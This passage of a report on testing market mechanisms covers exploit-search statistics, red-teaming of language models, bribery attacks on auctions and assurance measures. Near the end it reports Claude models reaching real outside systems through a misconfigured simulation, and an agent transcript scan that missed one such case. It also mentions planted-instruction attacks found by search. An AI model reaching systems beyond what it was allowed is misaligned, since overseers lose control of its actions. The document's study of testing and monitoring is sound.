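The computer scientist Marcel Böhme brought this approach to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). *STADS* treats each test input as an animal caught in a trap, and the "species" are the things an input can make a program do, such as run a particular piece of code. The estimator is useful even when a fuzzer has found no bugs, because it can count the pieces of code that only one input has reached. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the result is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. A market tester could count unusual patterns of prices and votes in the same way, as long as any new exploit would also produce a new pattern.

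But one attempt can discover many things at once, which distorts the count. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which four pieces of code have been reached exactly once after 99 inputs. The 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number jumps to 1,021. The formula now gives $1{,}021/100 = 10.21$, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached code no other input reached. Three inputs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

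In tests on eight programs, this correction cut the typical error to about a fifth. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate fell below that level 20 minutes later, while the original estimate was still above it after 24 hours. In a market, a single attempt that opens a false account might lead to several new exploits, so testers should count that attempt once.

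### Searches that learn

Most of the searches in earlier sections learn from what they find, so later attempts differ from earlier ones. For example, a fuzzer that builds on its most promising inputs becomes more likely to find a given bug as it runs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the term "adaptive bias" for the error this causes in estimates of what a search has missed.

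Nobody seems to have a reliable correction yet. When Lee and Böhme let their fuzzer learn, one existing estimator was typically about 2,600 times too low. Another was about 70 times too high, and their improved version of it was still about 33 times too high.

A tester can avoid the problem by freezing the searcher at the end and running it many times without further learning. The estimate then applies only to the frozen version. *NOVA* (2026) similarly notes that, for AI systems that search for new knowledge, the Good-Turing estimate describes what the current generator would produce next.

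### The rising cost of the next exploit

If an exploit has probability $p$ of turning up in each attempt, finding it takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Common exploits usually turn up first. If the remaining exploits have chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000, each takes on average twice as many attempts to find as the one before.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports experiments on almost 300 programs in which twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. In the paper's example, a company's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it runs 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more. Once it has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

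Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their data, and assumed that the machines could share discoveries instantly. A real search would need more machines than they calculated, because sharing takes time. Their result means that if a search quickly finds all the known exploits again, the designer has only weak evidence that few unknown ones remain.

The rule describes more of the same kind of search, but a different searcher may find a rare flaw easily. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying that experts find bugs that fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through the source code. Mozilla says that Claude Mythos Preview can now do this too, and in one Firefox release it fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

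### When the search finds nothing

If no attempt has found an exploit, $f_1$ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate for exploits is zero too, which is far too optimistic. The rule of three gives a more useful answer. If each attempt has probability $p$ of finding an exploit, then $n$ independent attempts all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

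After 10,000 attempts without an exploit, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the chance per attempt is below about 0.0003.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to get harmful answers from a language model. If 520 prompts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57 percent. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts falls below that bound, and 520 prompts would miss it 59 percent of the time.

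The attempts also have to be independent, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's formula implies that 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 2 percent.

When an attacker adjusts each message to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A tester would need about 30 campaigns, each starting afresh, to get the bound down to 10 percent.

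### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture estimates how many exploits exist, rather than how likely the next attempt is to find one. Suppose that one team finds 30 exploits and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the exploits, the total is

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50.$$

Together the teams found $30 + 20 - 12 = 38$ different exploits, so they missed about 12.

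Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. In *The Undiscovered*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2015) recommends the same method for software flaws, with three or more teams testing the same target independently. The simple formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which Geer acknowledges is unrealistic.

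Suppose a market has 40 easy exploits, which each team finds half the time, and 60 hard ones that neither team can find. On average, each team finds 20 exploits, and 10 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of $20 \times 20/10 = 40$, which is correct for the easy exploits but leaves out all 60 hard ones. Geer passes on a suggestion to estimate each level of difficulty separately, but this works only if at least two teams found some of the same flaws at each level.

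Testers can check the method against a known answer using a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI-driven systems searched software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* describes a later test in which an ordinary fuzzer, run on the same software, found 34 of the planted flaws and missed 22 that the AI systems had found.

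The two searches therefore had 32 flaws in common, and capture-recapture gives

$$\frac{54 \times 34}{32} \approx 57.$$

Together they had found 56 flaws, so the estimate suggests that they missed one or two, but they had missed seven. An underestimate is expected here because some flaws were much harder to find than others and nearly all the AI systems themselves used fuzzing.

### Planting flaws to measure the search

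Testers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting flaws and measuring the share that the searchers find. In DARPA's contest, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. They also found 18 real flaws. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, there were about $18/0.86 = 21$ in all, and the systems missed about three.

That is a big assumption. The organizers had deliberately made some of the planted flaws easy to find, to test how well the systems could repair them. The type of flaw also mattered. The ordinary fuzzer found 30 of 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The detection rate in C was a very poor guide to the rate in Java, and there is no reason to expect a rate measured on coding errors to hold for bribes.

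A detection rate also shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that a tester thinks there is an even chance that a market contains an exploit of the planted kind, and a search with a detection rate of 86 percent finds nothing. The chance that an exploit is there falls from 50 percent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.14}{0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5} \approx 12 \text{ percent.}$$

If the detection rate were only 17 percent, the chance would still be 45 percent. Kaur recommends such a check, called a positive control, and notes that AI laboratories almost never report one.

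One run is not enough to measure how often an attack succeeds. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by language models on the same vulnerable system. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85 percent of its runs, and Anthropic's Claude in 61 percent, although overloaded servers cut some of Claude's runs short. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target.

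### Attackers search in different places

All four estimates depend on what the searcher chose to try. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that users can often run into a bug that a fuzzer rarely triggers, because a fuzzer generates inputs at random while people use a program for a purpose. Attackers differ from both because once they find an exploit, they will use it every time, however rarely the tester's search would have found it.

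Real attackers had already exploited all 22 contracts in Peng and colleagues' test, but the agents failed in 110 attempts to exploit them. Applying the rule of three mechanically to those failures puts the chance of success below 2.7 percent. That figure applies only to those agents under those conditions, and a designer who took it as a measure of the contracts' safety would have been wrong about all 22.

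*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how to adjust for such a difference. The paper deals with the safety systems of nuclear power stations, which have to respond to many kinds of emergency. Engineers may test the response to one kind often and to another rarely, and the emergencies may occur in different proportions in operation.

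In terms of exploits, divide the possible attempts into classes. Let $s_i$ be the share of the search that went into class $i$, and $a_i$ the share of an attacker's attempts in that class. If the search made $n$ attempts and found nothing, the attacker's chance of success per attempt is at most about

$$\frac{3}{n} \times \max_i \frac{a_i}{s_i}$$

with 95 percent confidence. The first part is the rule of three. The second is the largest ratio between the attacker's share and the searcher's, because in the worst case all the undiscovered risk is in the class that the search neglected most.

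For example, suppose a search makes 9,990 attempts at trading and 10 at bribery, and none succeeds. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the success rate. An attacker who only offers bribes has $a_i = 1$ for bribery, while the searcher had $s_i = 0.001$. The ratio is 1,000, so the bound becomes 30 percent, the same as applying the rule of three to the 10 bribery attempts alone.

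If the search never tried bribery, $s_i$ is zero and the ratio is infinite. A probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so the formula then rules out nothing.

When testers know which class of cases they have neglected, adding relatively few tests of that class can greatly lower the upper bound on the probability of failure. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, only 6 of 3,000 tests covered one type of emergency. The bound was 0.1 percent if that type was equally rare in operation, but 5.1 percent if it made up about a tenth of cases. Adding 300 tests of that type reduced the 5.1 percent bound to about 0.2 percent.

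A designer can do the same for each channel on a list, but the classes have to be narrow enough. Ten tests with outright bribes give little evidence about a P + epsilon promise, even though both are side payments. A channel nobody has thought of gets no extra tests, because it is not on the list. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result on one set of inputs gives no upper bound on the risk from another, unless something is known about how the two are related.

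### Models that miss the same exploits

Capture-recapture assumes that an exploit found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. Two language models may violate this assumption even if they never communicate, because they learned from much of the same text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies had built them. The study suggests overlapping training data as one cause, along with similar training methods and designs. Copies of the same model also add little to each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the average correlation between their errors was 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that $N$ correlated ones are worth then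 gives

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

for ten agents, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

Some of this agreement may come from differences in question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. The agreement was also measured in forecasting, and models that make similar forecasts might still search for exploits differently.

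Capture-recapture underestimates the total when teams have more finds in common than independent teams would, whether because of shared training or because some exploits are easier to find. Suppose again that there are 50 exploits and that two models find 30 and 20, but shared training gives them 18 finds in common instead of 12. The formula gives $30 \times 20/18 \approx 33$. The models have found 32 different exploits, so only one appears to be missing, when the true number is 18.

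The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team looks only at code and the other only at bribes, because they will have few finds in common. If the teams use similar models, though, the estimated total is best treated as a minimum. Mozilla says it has found no category of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. That is good evidence that the model covers what experts cover, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw that both would miss.

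### What each kind of search has reached

The table below compares the main search methods. The costs are in different units and cover different targets, so they give only a rough idea of scale. A blank cell means evidence is missing, not that the method failed.

To show that only one method can find an exploit, testers would have to try the others on the same target, and few have done so. DARPA's contest comes close, but its AI systems also ran fuzzers, so the 22 extra flaws show what language models add to fuzzing rather than what they find alone. For bounties, the closest evidence comes from the audit contests behind EVMbench, although newer agents would probably find more of those flaws than the original agents did.

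None of the results in the table involves altering the event or making threats. For an attacker who uses either channel, the searchers' share of attempts is zero.

| Method | Channels reached | Cost | Evidence of exploits found only this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population search | Reporting, through well-timed votes combined with secret mining | For the first successful Go adversaries, about 14% of the computing power used to train their opponent | |
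| Novelty search | Influencing a language model through instructions planted in files | 150 seconds for the run that found six attacks | |
| Language-model agents | Code, trading, influencing other participants, and loopholes in written rules | $1.22 per smart contract, or about $152 per task in DARPA's contest | 22 planted software flaws that a fuzzer missed |
| Bounties | Mostly code, but also side payments, influencing the judge and wording in the Kleros pilot | From hundreds of dollars to $2 million per flaw, plus the cost of sorting reports | More than half of the flaws in EVMbench, which the best of the original agents missed |

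## Can widened search certify a mechanism against agents smarter than the searchers?

Someone about to trust a market with $100 million wants to know that no participant, however capable, can gain more than a certain amount by exploiting it, not just an estimate of what a longer search would probably find. A certificate is a justified upper bound on that gain.

A search gives a bound in the other direction. Let $A$ be all the actions open to a participant and $T$ the actions that the search has tried. Then

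$$\max_{a \in T} \text{gain}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{gain}(a) \;\le\; U.$$

The number on the left comes from the search, and $U$ comes from a certificate. If a search has found an exploit worth $40,000, the most anyone could gain is at least $40,000, but it might be $40,001 or $40 million. Finding a bigger exploit raises the number on the left, but a search that finds nothing does not lower $U$.

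The exception is an exhaustive search, where $T = A$. A program that checks every possible ballot in a small election produces a certificate for that election. But widening a search usually makes it harder to exhaust, because including free-form messages or smart contracts makes $A$ far too large.

### Agreement, diminishing returns and better searchers

If several independent teams find no exploit, that is good evidence against exploits that any of them could have found. But the teams may all lack the same ability, so even completely independent failures can be weak evidence about what a better model would find. Suppose an exploit has eight steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the exploit once in 256 attempts on average. If five teams run this model 20 times each, all 100 attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time. A better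 model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed in 43 percent of its attempts.

The same example shows the problem with arguing from diminishing returns. The weaker model may have almost stopped finding new exploits, but its rate of discovery depends on its own ability as much as on how many exploits remain in the market.

Searchers improve, so a designer should rerun the search whenever a stronger model comes out. But attackers get stronger models too, and some may get one first. A market that will hold money for five years has to withstand agents that nobody can test it against today.

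In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and defending language models, using attacks that imitated human red teams. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social-science parts of a general knowledge test also tended to succeed more often, which may mean that understanding people helps.

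If a strong language model settles a market's disputes, a weaker red team will therefore probably fail to fool it, and that failure will mostly reflect the capability gap between them. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts an attack's success from this gap. A designer could use such a curve to forecast how a stronger attacker would do, which is more useful than assuming that it would fail too. But a stronger attacker could exceed the forecast, which covers only the kinds of attack they tested. General capability is not a reliable defense either, since an adversary that amateurs could beat at Go learned to defeat the superhuman program KataGo.

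### What a proof can guarantee

A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose that an item is worth $v$ to you and the highest rival bid is $m$. Winning earns you $v - m$ and losing earns nothing. Your own bid affects only whether you win, not what you pay, so the most that any bid can earn is

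$$\max(v - m,\; 0).$$

An honest bid always earns this amount, because it wins when $v$ is above $m$ and loses when $v$ is below $m$. If the item is worth $100 to you and the highest rival bid is $90, any bid above $90 earns $10 and any bid below $90 earns nothing.

This short argument covers infinitely many bids, none of which has to be tested. It applies to an agent of any intelligence because no better bid exists. In the formula at the start of this section, $U$ is zero.

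But the action space in the proof is one bid by one bidder. If the third-highest bid is $40, you could pay the runner-up $25 not to bid. The price would fall from $90 to $40, leaving each of you $25 better off.

Adding even one honest-looking choice can break the proof. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (2025) covers auctions where news of the sale spreads through the bidders' contacts, so bidders choose whom to tell as well as what to bid. Suppose your highest known rival will bid $60, and a friend who would bid $90 can hear about the sale only from you. In a second-price auction, keeping quiet saves you $30. Theorists have found rules that make honesty the best policy in this larger game, but they needed a new theorem with four conditions to identify them.

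### An exact answer to compare with a search

For many useful mechanisms, nobody has a proof like the one above. When *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) appeared, theorists did not know which strategyproof auction raises the most revenue, even for two bidders and two items. An earlier method, RegretNet, instead trains a neural network to run the auction. The network takes the bids and returns each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item. Training rewards revenue and penalizes regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting.

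RegretNet estimates regret using gradient ascent, a search that starts with a bid and repeatedly changes it slightly to raise the bidder's payoff. The search can stop at a bid that gives a higher payoff than similar bids but a lower one than a very different bid.

Curry and colleagues computed the regret exactly:

1. They rebuilt the network from parts that an exact solver can handle. Most of its units return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off.
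2. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a simple formula, and finding the best misreport is much easier. But a layer of 128 units has $2^{128}$ combinations of settings, far too many to try.
3. The solver therefore treats the combinations in groups. For each group it calculates an upper bound on what a bidder could gain. If the bound is below the gain from a misreport it has already found, it discards the whole group.
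4. When no groups remain, the best misreport found is the best one that exists.

The third step is what gradient ascent lacks. It gives a reason to ignore the bids that nobody has tried.

The table compares the two methods. Each item is worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, so the most anyone can gain from an auction is 2.

| Auction | Average gain found by search | Average gain computed exactly | Share found |
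|---|---|---|---|
| One bidder, two items | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| One bidder, two items, trained for faster solving | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% |
| Two bidders, two items | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% |
| Two bidders, two items, trained for faster solving, with no built-in limit on payments | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% |

Across all nine comparisons, the search found between 53 and 84 percent of the true average, even with 1,000 steps per bid. The two columns use different random cases, but the samples are large enough that chance does not explain the gap. This search covered only a couple of numbers. A search through messages or contracts has far more possibilities to cover, and usually nobody can compute an exact answer to compare it with.

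Revenue alone can also show that an exploit exists, as it did in one of the results. With one bidder and two items, the best strategyproof auction is known and earns 0.55 on average. The learned auctions earned between 0.568 and 0.593. No strategyproof auction can earn that much, so the bidder must have had something to gain by misreporting.

Each certificate from the exact method covers only one bidder's misreports for one set of true values. Curry and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 random sets of values, and a few had gains of about 0.1, several times the average. Sets they didn't sample could allow larger gains, and the averages are estimates even though each number in them is exact. The certificates also don't cover two bidders who misreport together. The calculation slows as auctions grow. It took an average of 161 seconds per case with two bidders and three items, and the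 largest auctions in the study had three of each.

### How a promise gets around a certificate

A certificate assumes that participants' payoffs come only from the mechanism. The P + epsilon attack breaks this assumption by having an outsider promise participants extra payments. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that such promises can cost the outsider nothing, even in ordinary situations.

In the example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

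| | Agent 2 uses the fast one | Agent 2 uses the slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the fast one | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses the slow one | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Each agent would like to be alone on the fast provider. An outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both use the slow one. If agent 2 uses the fast provider, agent 1 now earns 13 from the fast one and 4 from the slow one. If agent 2 uses the slow provider, agent 1 earns 6 from the fast one and 2 from the slow one. Agent 1 therefore always prefers the fast provider, while agent 2 earns more from the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They end up on different providers and the outsider pays nothing. The promises prevent congestion, but they also let the outsider decide who gets the better service.

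The same method defeats the second-price auction. Suppose that Ann values a painting at $100 and Ben values it at $90. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays $90. An outsider who wants Ben to have the painting for nothing makes two promises:

- Ann gets $101 if she bids zero and Ben bids anything except $200.
- Ben gets $111 if he bids $200 and Ann bids anything except zero.

If Ben bids $200, Ann would have to pay at least that much to win, so she loses nothing by bidding zero. If he bids anything else, the $101 is more than she could make from the painting. If Ann bids zero, Ben gets the painting for free by bidding $200. If she bids more, he can lose at most $110 by winning, and the promise covers that loss.

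Bidding zero is now a dominant strategy for Ann, and bidding $200 is one for Ben. Ben gets the painting and the seller gets nothing. The outsider owes nothing on either promise and only has to show that $111 is available.

The proof that the auction is strategyproof is still correct. It shows that honest bids are best under the auction's own payoffs, but the outsider has changed those payoffs. It also doesn't show that honest bidding is the only equilibrium. Ann bidding zero and Ben bidding $200 was already an equilibrium before the outsider intervened, which is why the outsider can impose it without paying anything.

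In this example the outsider knows roughly what the painting is worth to each bidder. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that imposing an outcome for free is generally impossible when bidders' values are private. They also prove an exception for some versions of the VCG mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several items. In those versions, an outsider can impose for free any equilibrium that holds whatever the bidders' values are.

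A designer can try to remove the conditions the attack needs. An outsider cannot pay bidders according to their bids if the bids stay secret and bidders cannot prove what they bid. People may also refuse the offer, as most jurors did in the Kleros pilot. But neither defense is part of the proof, so each needs its own evidence.

### Exploits that exist but are hard to find

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that when an outsider would be satisfied with any of several outcomes, deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem (its square or cube, say). Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but proving this would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

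In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed using this kind of difficulty to protect elections. Theorists had shown in the 1970s that with three or more candidates, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. Since they could not remove these exploits, Bartholdi and colleagues looked for a rule that would make them hard to find. They found one where counting the votes is easy, but deciding whether a dishonest ballot could elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard.

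This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness because the exploit still exists. It also applies to the hardest cases as the number of candidates grows. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, and a program can try them all instantly. Even in large elections, the typical case may be much easier than the hardest one.

Still, the guarantee does not assume that attackers have limited intelligence. A superhuman agent cannot find a polynomial-time method if none exists, but it can find the shortcuts that do exist, including ones everybody had assumed were impossible.

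### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not establish how slow the best method has to be. To bound that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

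In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, each with an algorithm from one of its AI models. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms solve 3SAT in time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent still grows almost as fast as $n$, but not quite, and that is enough to make the hypothesis false.

Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the improvement from 3SAT to every problem for which a standard model of a computer can check a proposed answer in a given number of steps. Looking for an exploit in a simulated market is such a problem, since a tester can check a proposed exploit by running it. Translating a problem into 3SAT can cancel the saving by adding variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026)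 mentions several problems where this happens because the parts of a solution have to be connected to each other, which takes about $n \log n$ variables to express.

So a designer can no longer argue from ETH that an attack must take $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. NP-hardness results, including that of Bartholdi and colleagues, still hold after the refutation because their proofs don't use ETH, and whether P equals NP remains open.

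Most of the lost results also have close replacements. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, under which the exponent cannot shrink to a lower power of the problem's size, such as $n^{0.99}$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. For the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once and returns to the start, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of $n^{0.49}$.

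The new algorithms are also useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. After several improvements, the estimate for general 3SAT is about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables, a number with some 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also proves, using the same estimation method, that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot help below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so a usable improvement would need a different idea.

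The larger effect is on how much to trust unproved hypotheses. ETH had guided research for more than 25 years, although not everyone believed it. Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing skeptic, said in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo told AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?* that the result does not threaten computer security, but that follow-up work might require stronger encryption and make data protected years ago readable.

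### What the new weaknesses in cryptography change

Most electronic mechanisms rely on cryptography to keep certain moves out of the action space. A model of a blockchain vote, for example, leaves out voting with someone else's tokens, which would require forging a digital signature, and reading sealed votes early, which would require breaking the method that hides them. Both omissions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any participant to solve.

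In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws "have always existed", so every earlier searcher had either missed them or kept them secret. Widely used cryptography attracts many skilled attackers, so this case counts against relying on agreement among searchers.

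The announcement undermines any mechanism that depends on the affected algorithms. The companies have not named those algorithms, so a designer can't tell from the announcement whether a particular blockchain's signatures are at risk. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", while the companies saw no immediate danger to the public.

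The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. The findings also do not affect proofs of strategyproofness, which do not depend on cryptography, although an auctioneer may still need cryptography to know who sent each bid.

New post-quantum methods can still have weaknesses. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

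The joint statement defends such testing by arguing that cryptographic systems earn trust when they survive attempts to break them. That is reasonable when no proof is available, but the trust has to be provisional. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. A market designer can prepare by making the signature scheme replaceable without rebuilding the market. Secrecy is harder to repair because an encrypted vote on a public blockchain stays there. A later break could reveal how each person voted, and a briber could agree in advance to pay when that happens.

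### Assurance without a full certificate

A designer who cannot certify the whole mechanism can still make narrower claims. The table lists five measures, the claim each one supports, and what would defeat that claim.

| Measure | Claim it supports | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed interface | Nobody can gain more than a proved amount through the moves that the interface accepts | Participants who can act outside it |
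| Capped stakes | No exploit can take more than the cap | A flaw shared by many markets, or harm outside the market |
| Staged use | The mechanism has worked at the present stakes with the present participants | Attackers who wait for higher stakes |
| Standing bounty | Probably no finder who would rather have the bounty knows of an exploit within its scope | Finders who doubt that they will be paid, or who want something other than money |
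| Power to halt | An attack can continue only until somebody notices and stops it | Attacks that finish in one step or that nobody notices |

A closed interface brings the real action space closer to the one in the proof. For example, an auction for software agents might accept one number from each and give them no way to exchange messages. The designer has to check that the interface is in fact closed. In September 2026, Anthropic described tests in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation without internet access, reached real outside systems because of a misconfiguration. Owners can also make deals on behalf of their agents, which no interface prevents.

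A cap on stakes limits losses even when nobody knows what the exploit is. If a market's contracts hold $10,000 in total, no trade, bribe or coding error can take more than $10,000 from them. The cap should apply to the whole market rather than to each account. If 500 such markets run the same code, a flaw in it could cost $5 million, so they also need a joint limit.

In a decision market, the decision itself may put more at risk than the money traders stake. Traders with $5,000 between them could approve the sale of a treasury worth $5 million. The designer has to limit what a decision can do, for example by restricting the market to small or reversible choices.

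Staged use means raising such limits gradually. This works best if attackers would rather strike early. Suppose that the cap is $10,000 and will double in three months, and that an attacker knows of an exploit that will work only once. There is a 60 percent chance that someone else will report it before then. Waiting is worth $0.4 \times 20{,}000 = 8{,}000$ dollars, so the attacker does better to take the $10,000 now, and the designer learns about the flaw cheaply. In general, waiting pays only if

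$$r \times s > 1,$$

where $r$ is the factor by which the cap will grow and $s$ is the chance that the exploit will still work. Raising the cap a hundredfold in one step would make it worth waiting even if that chance were only 2 percent.

The condition also shows why staging protects less against an agent much more capable than everyone else. If nobody else can find the exploit, $s$ is close to 1, and the agent does better to wait at almost any rate of growth. The designer would then see a quiet first year whether or not such an agent had found a flaw.

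A designer can also benefit when the models used for searching are released in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Defenders with access could then search with tools that most attackers lacked. Their search would support a claim about the mechanism's resistance to attackers who use the same model or a weaker one, for as long as the restriction lasts.

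A standing bounty makes it more likely that somebody reports an exploit before the next stage, which lowers $s$. It also works better with a cap. If the cap is $100,000, a $100,000 bounty at least matches anything the finder could take from the market, even if they were certain to keep the proceeds. If 20 markets share the flaw, the bounty has to match what the finder could take from all of them. Side bets can make an exploit worth more than the cap.

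Being able to halt a mechanism limits losses only if money leaves it slowly. If withdrawals are capped at $50,000 an hour, and it takes three hours to notice an attack and one more to stop it, an attacker can withdraw at most $200,000. Without the cap, an attack that uses a flash loan could finish in a single transaction, before anyone could react.

The search for attacks under way can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first had AI agents scan 141,000 transcripts for cases like those in its September account, and missed one of the four. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. A designer should therefore plan for an attack that lasts much longer than the expected three hours. Whoever can halt the market also becomes a target for bribes, threats and deception.
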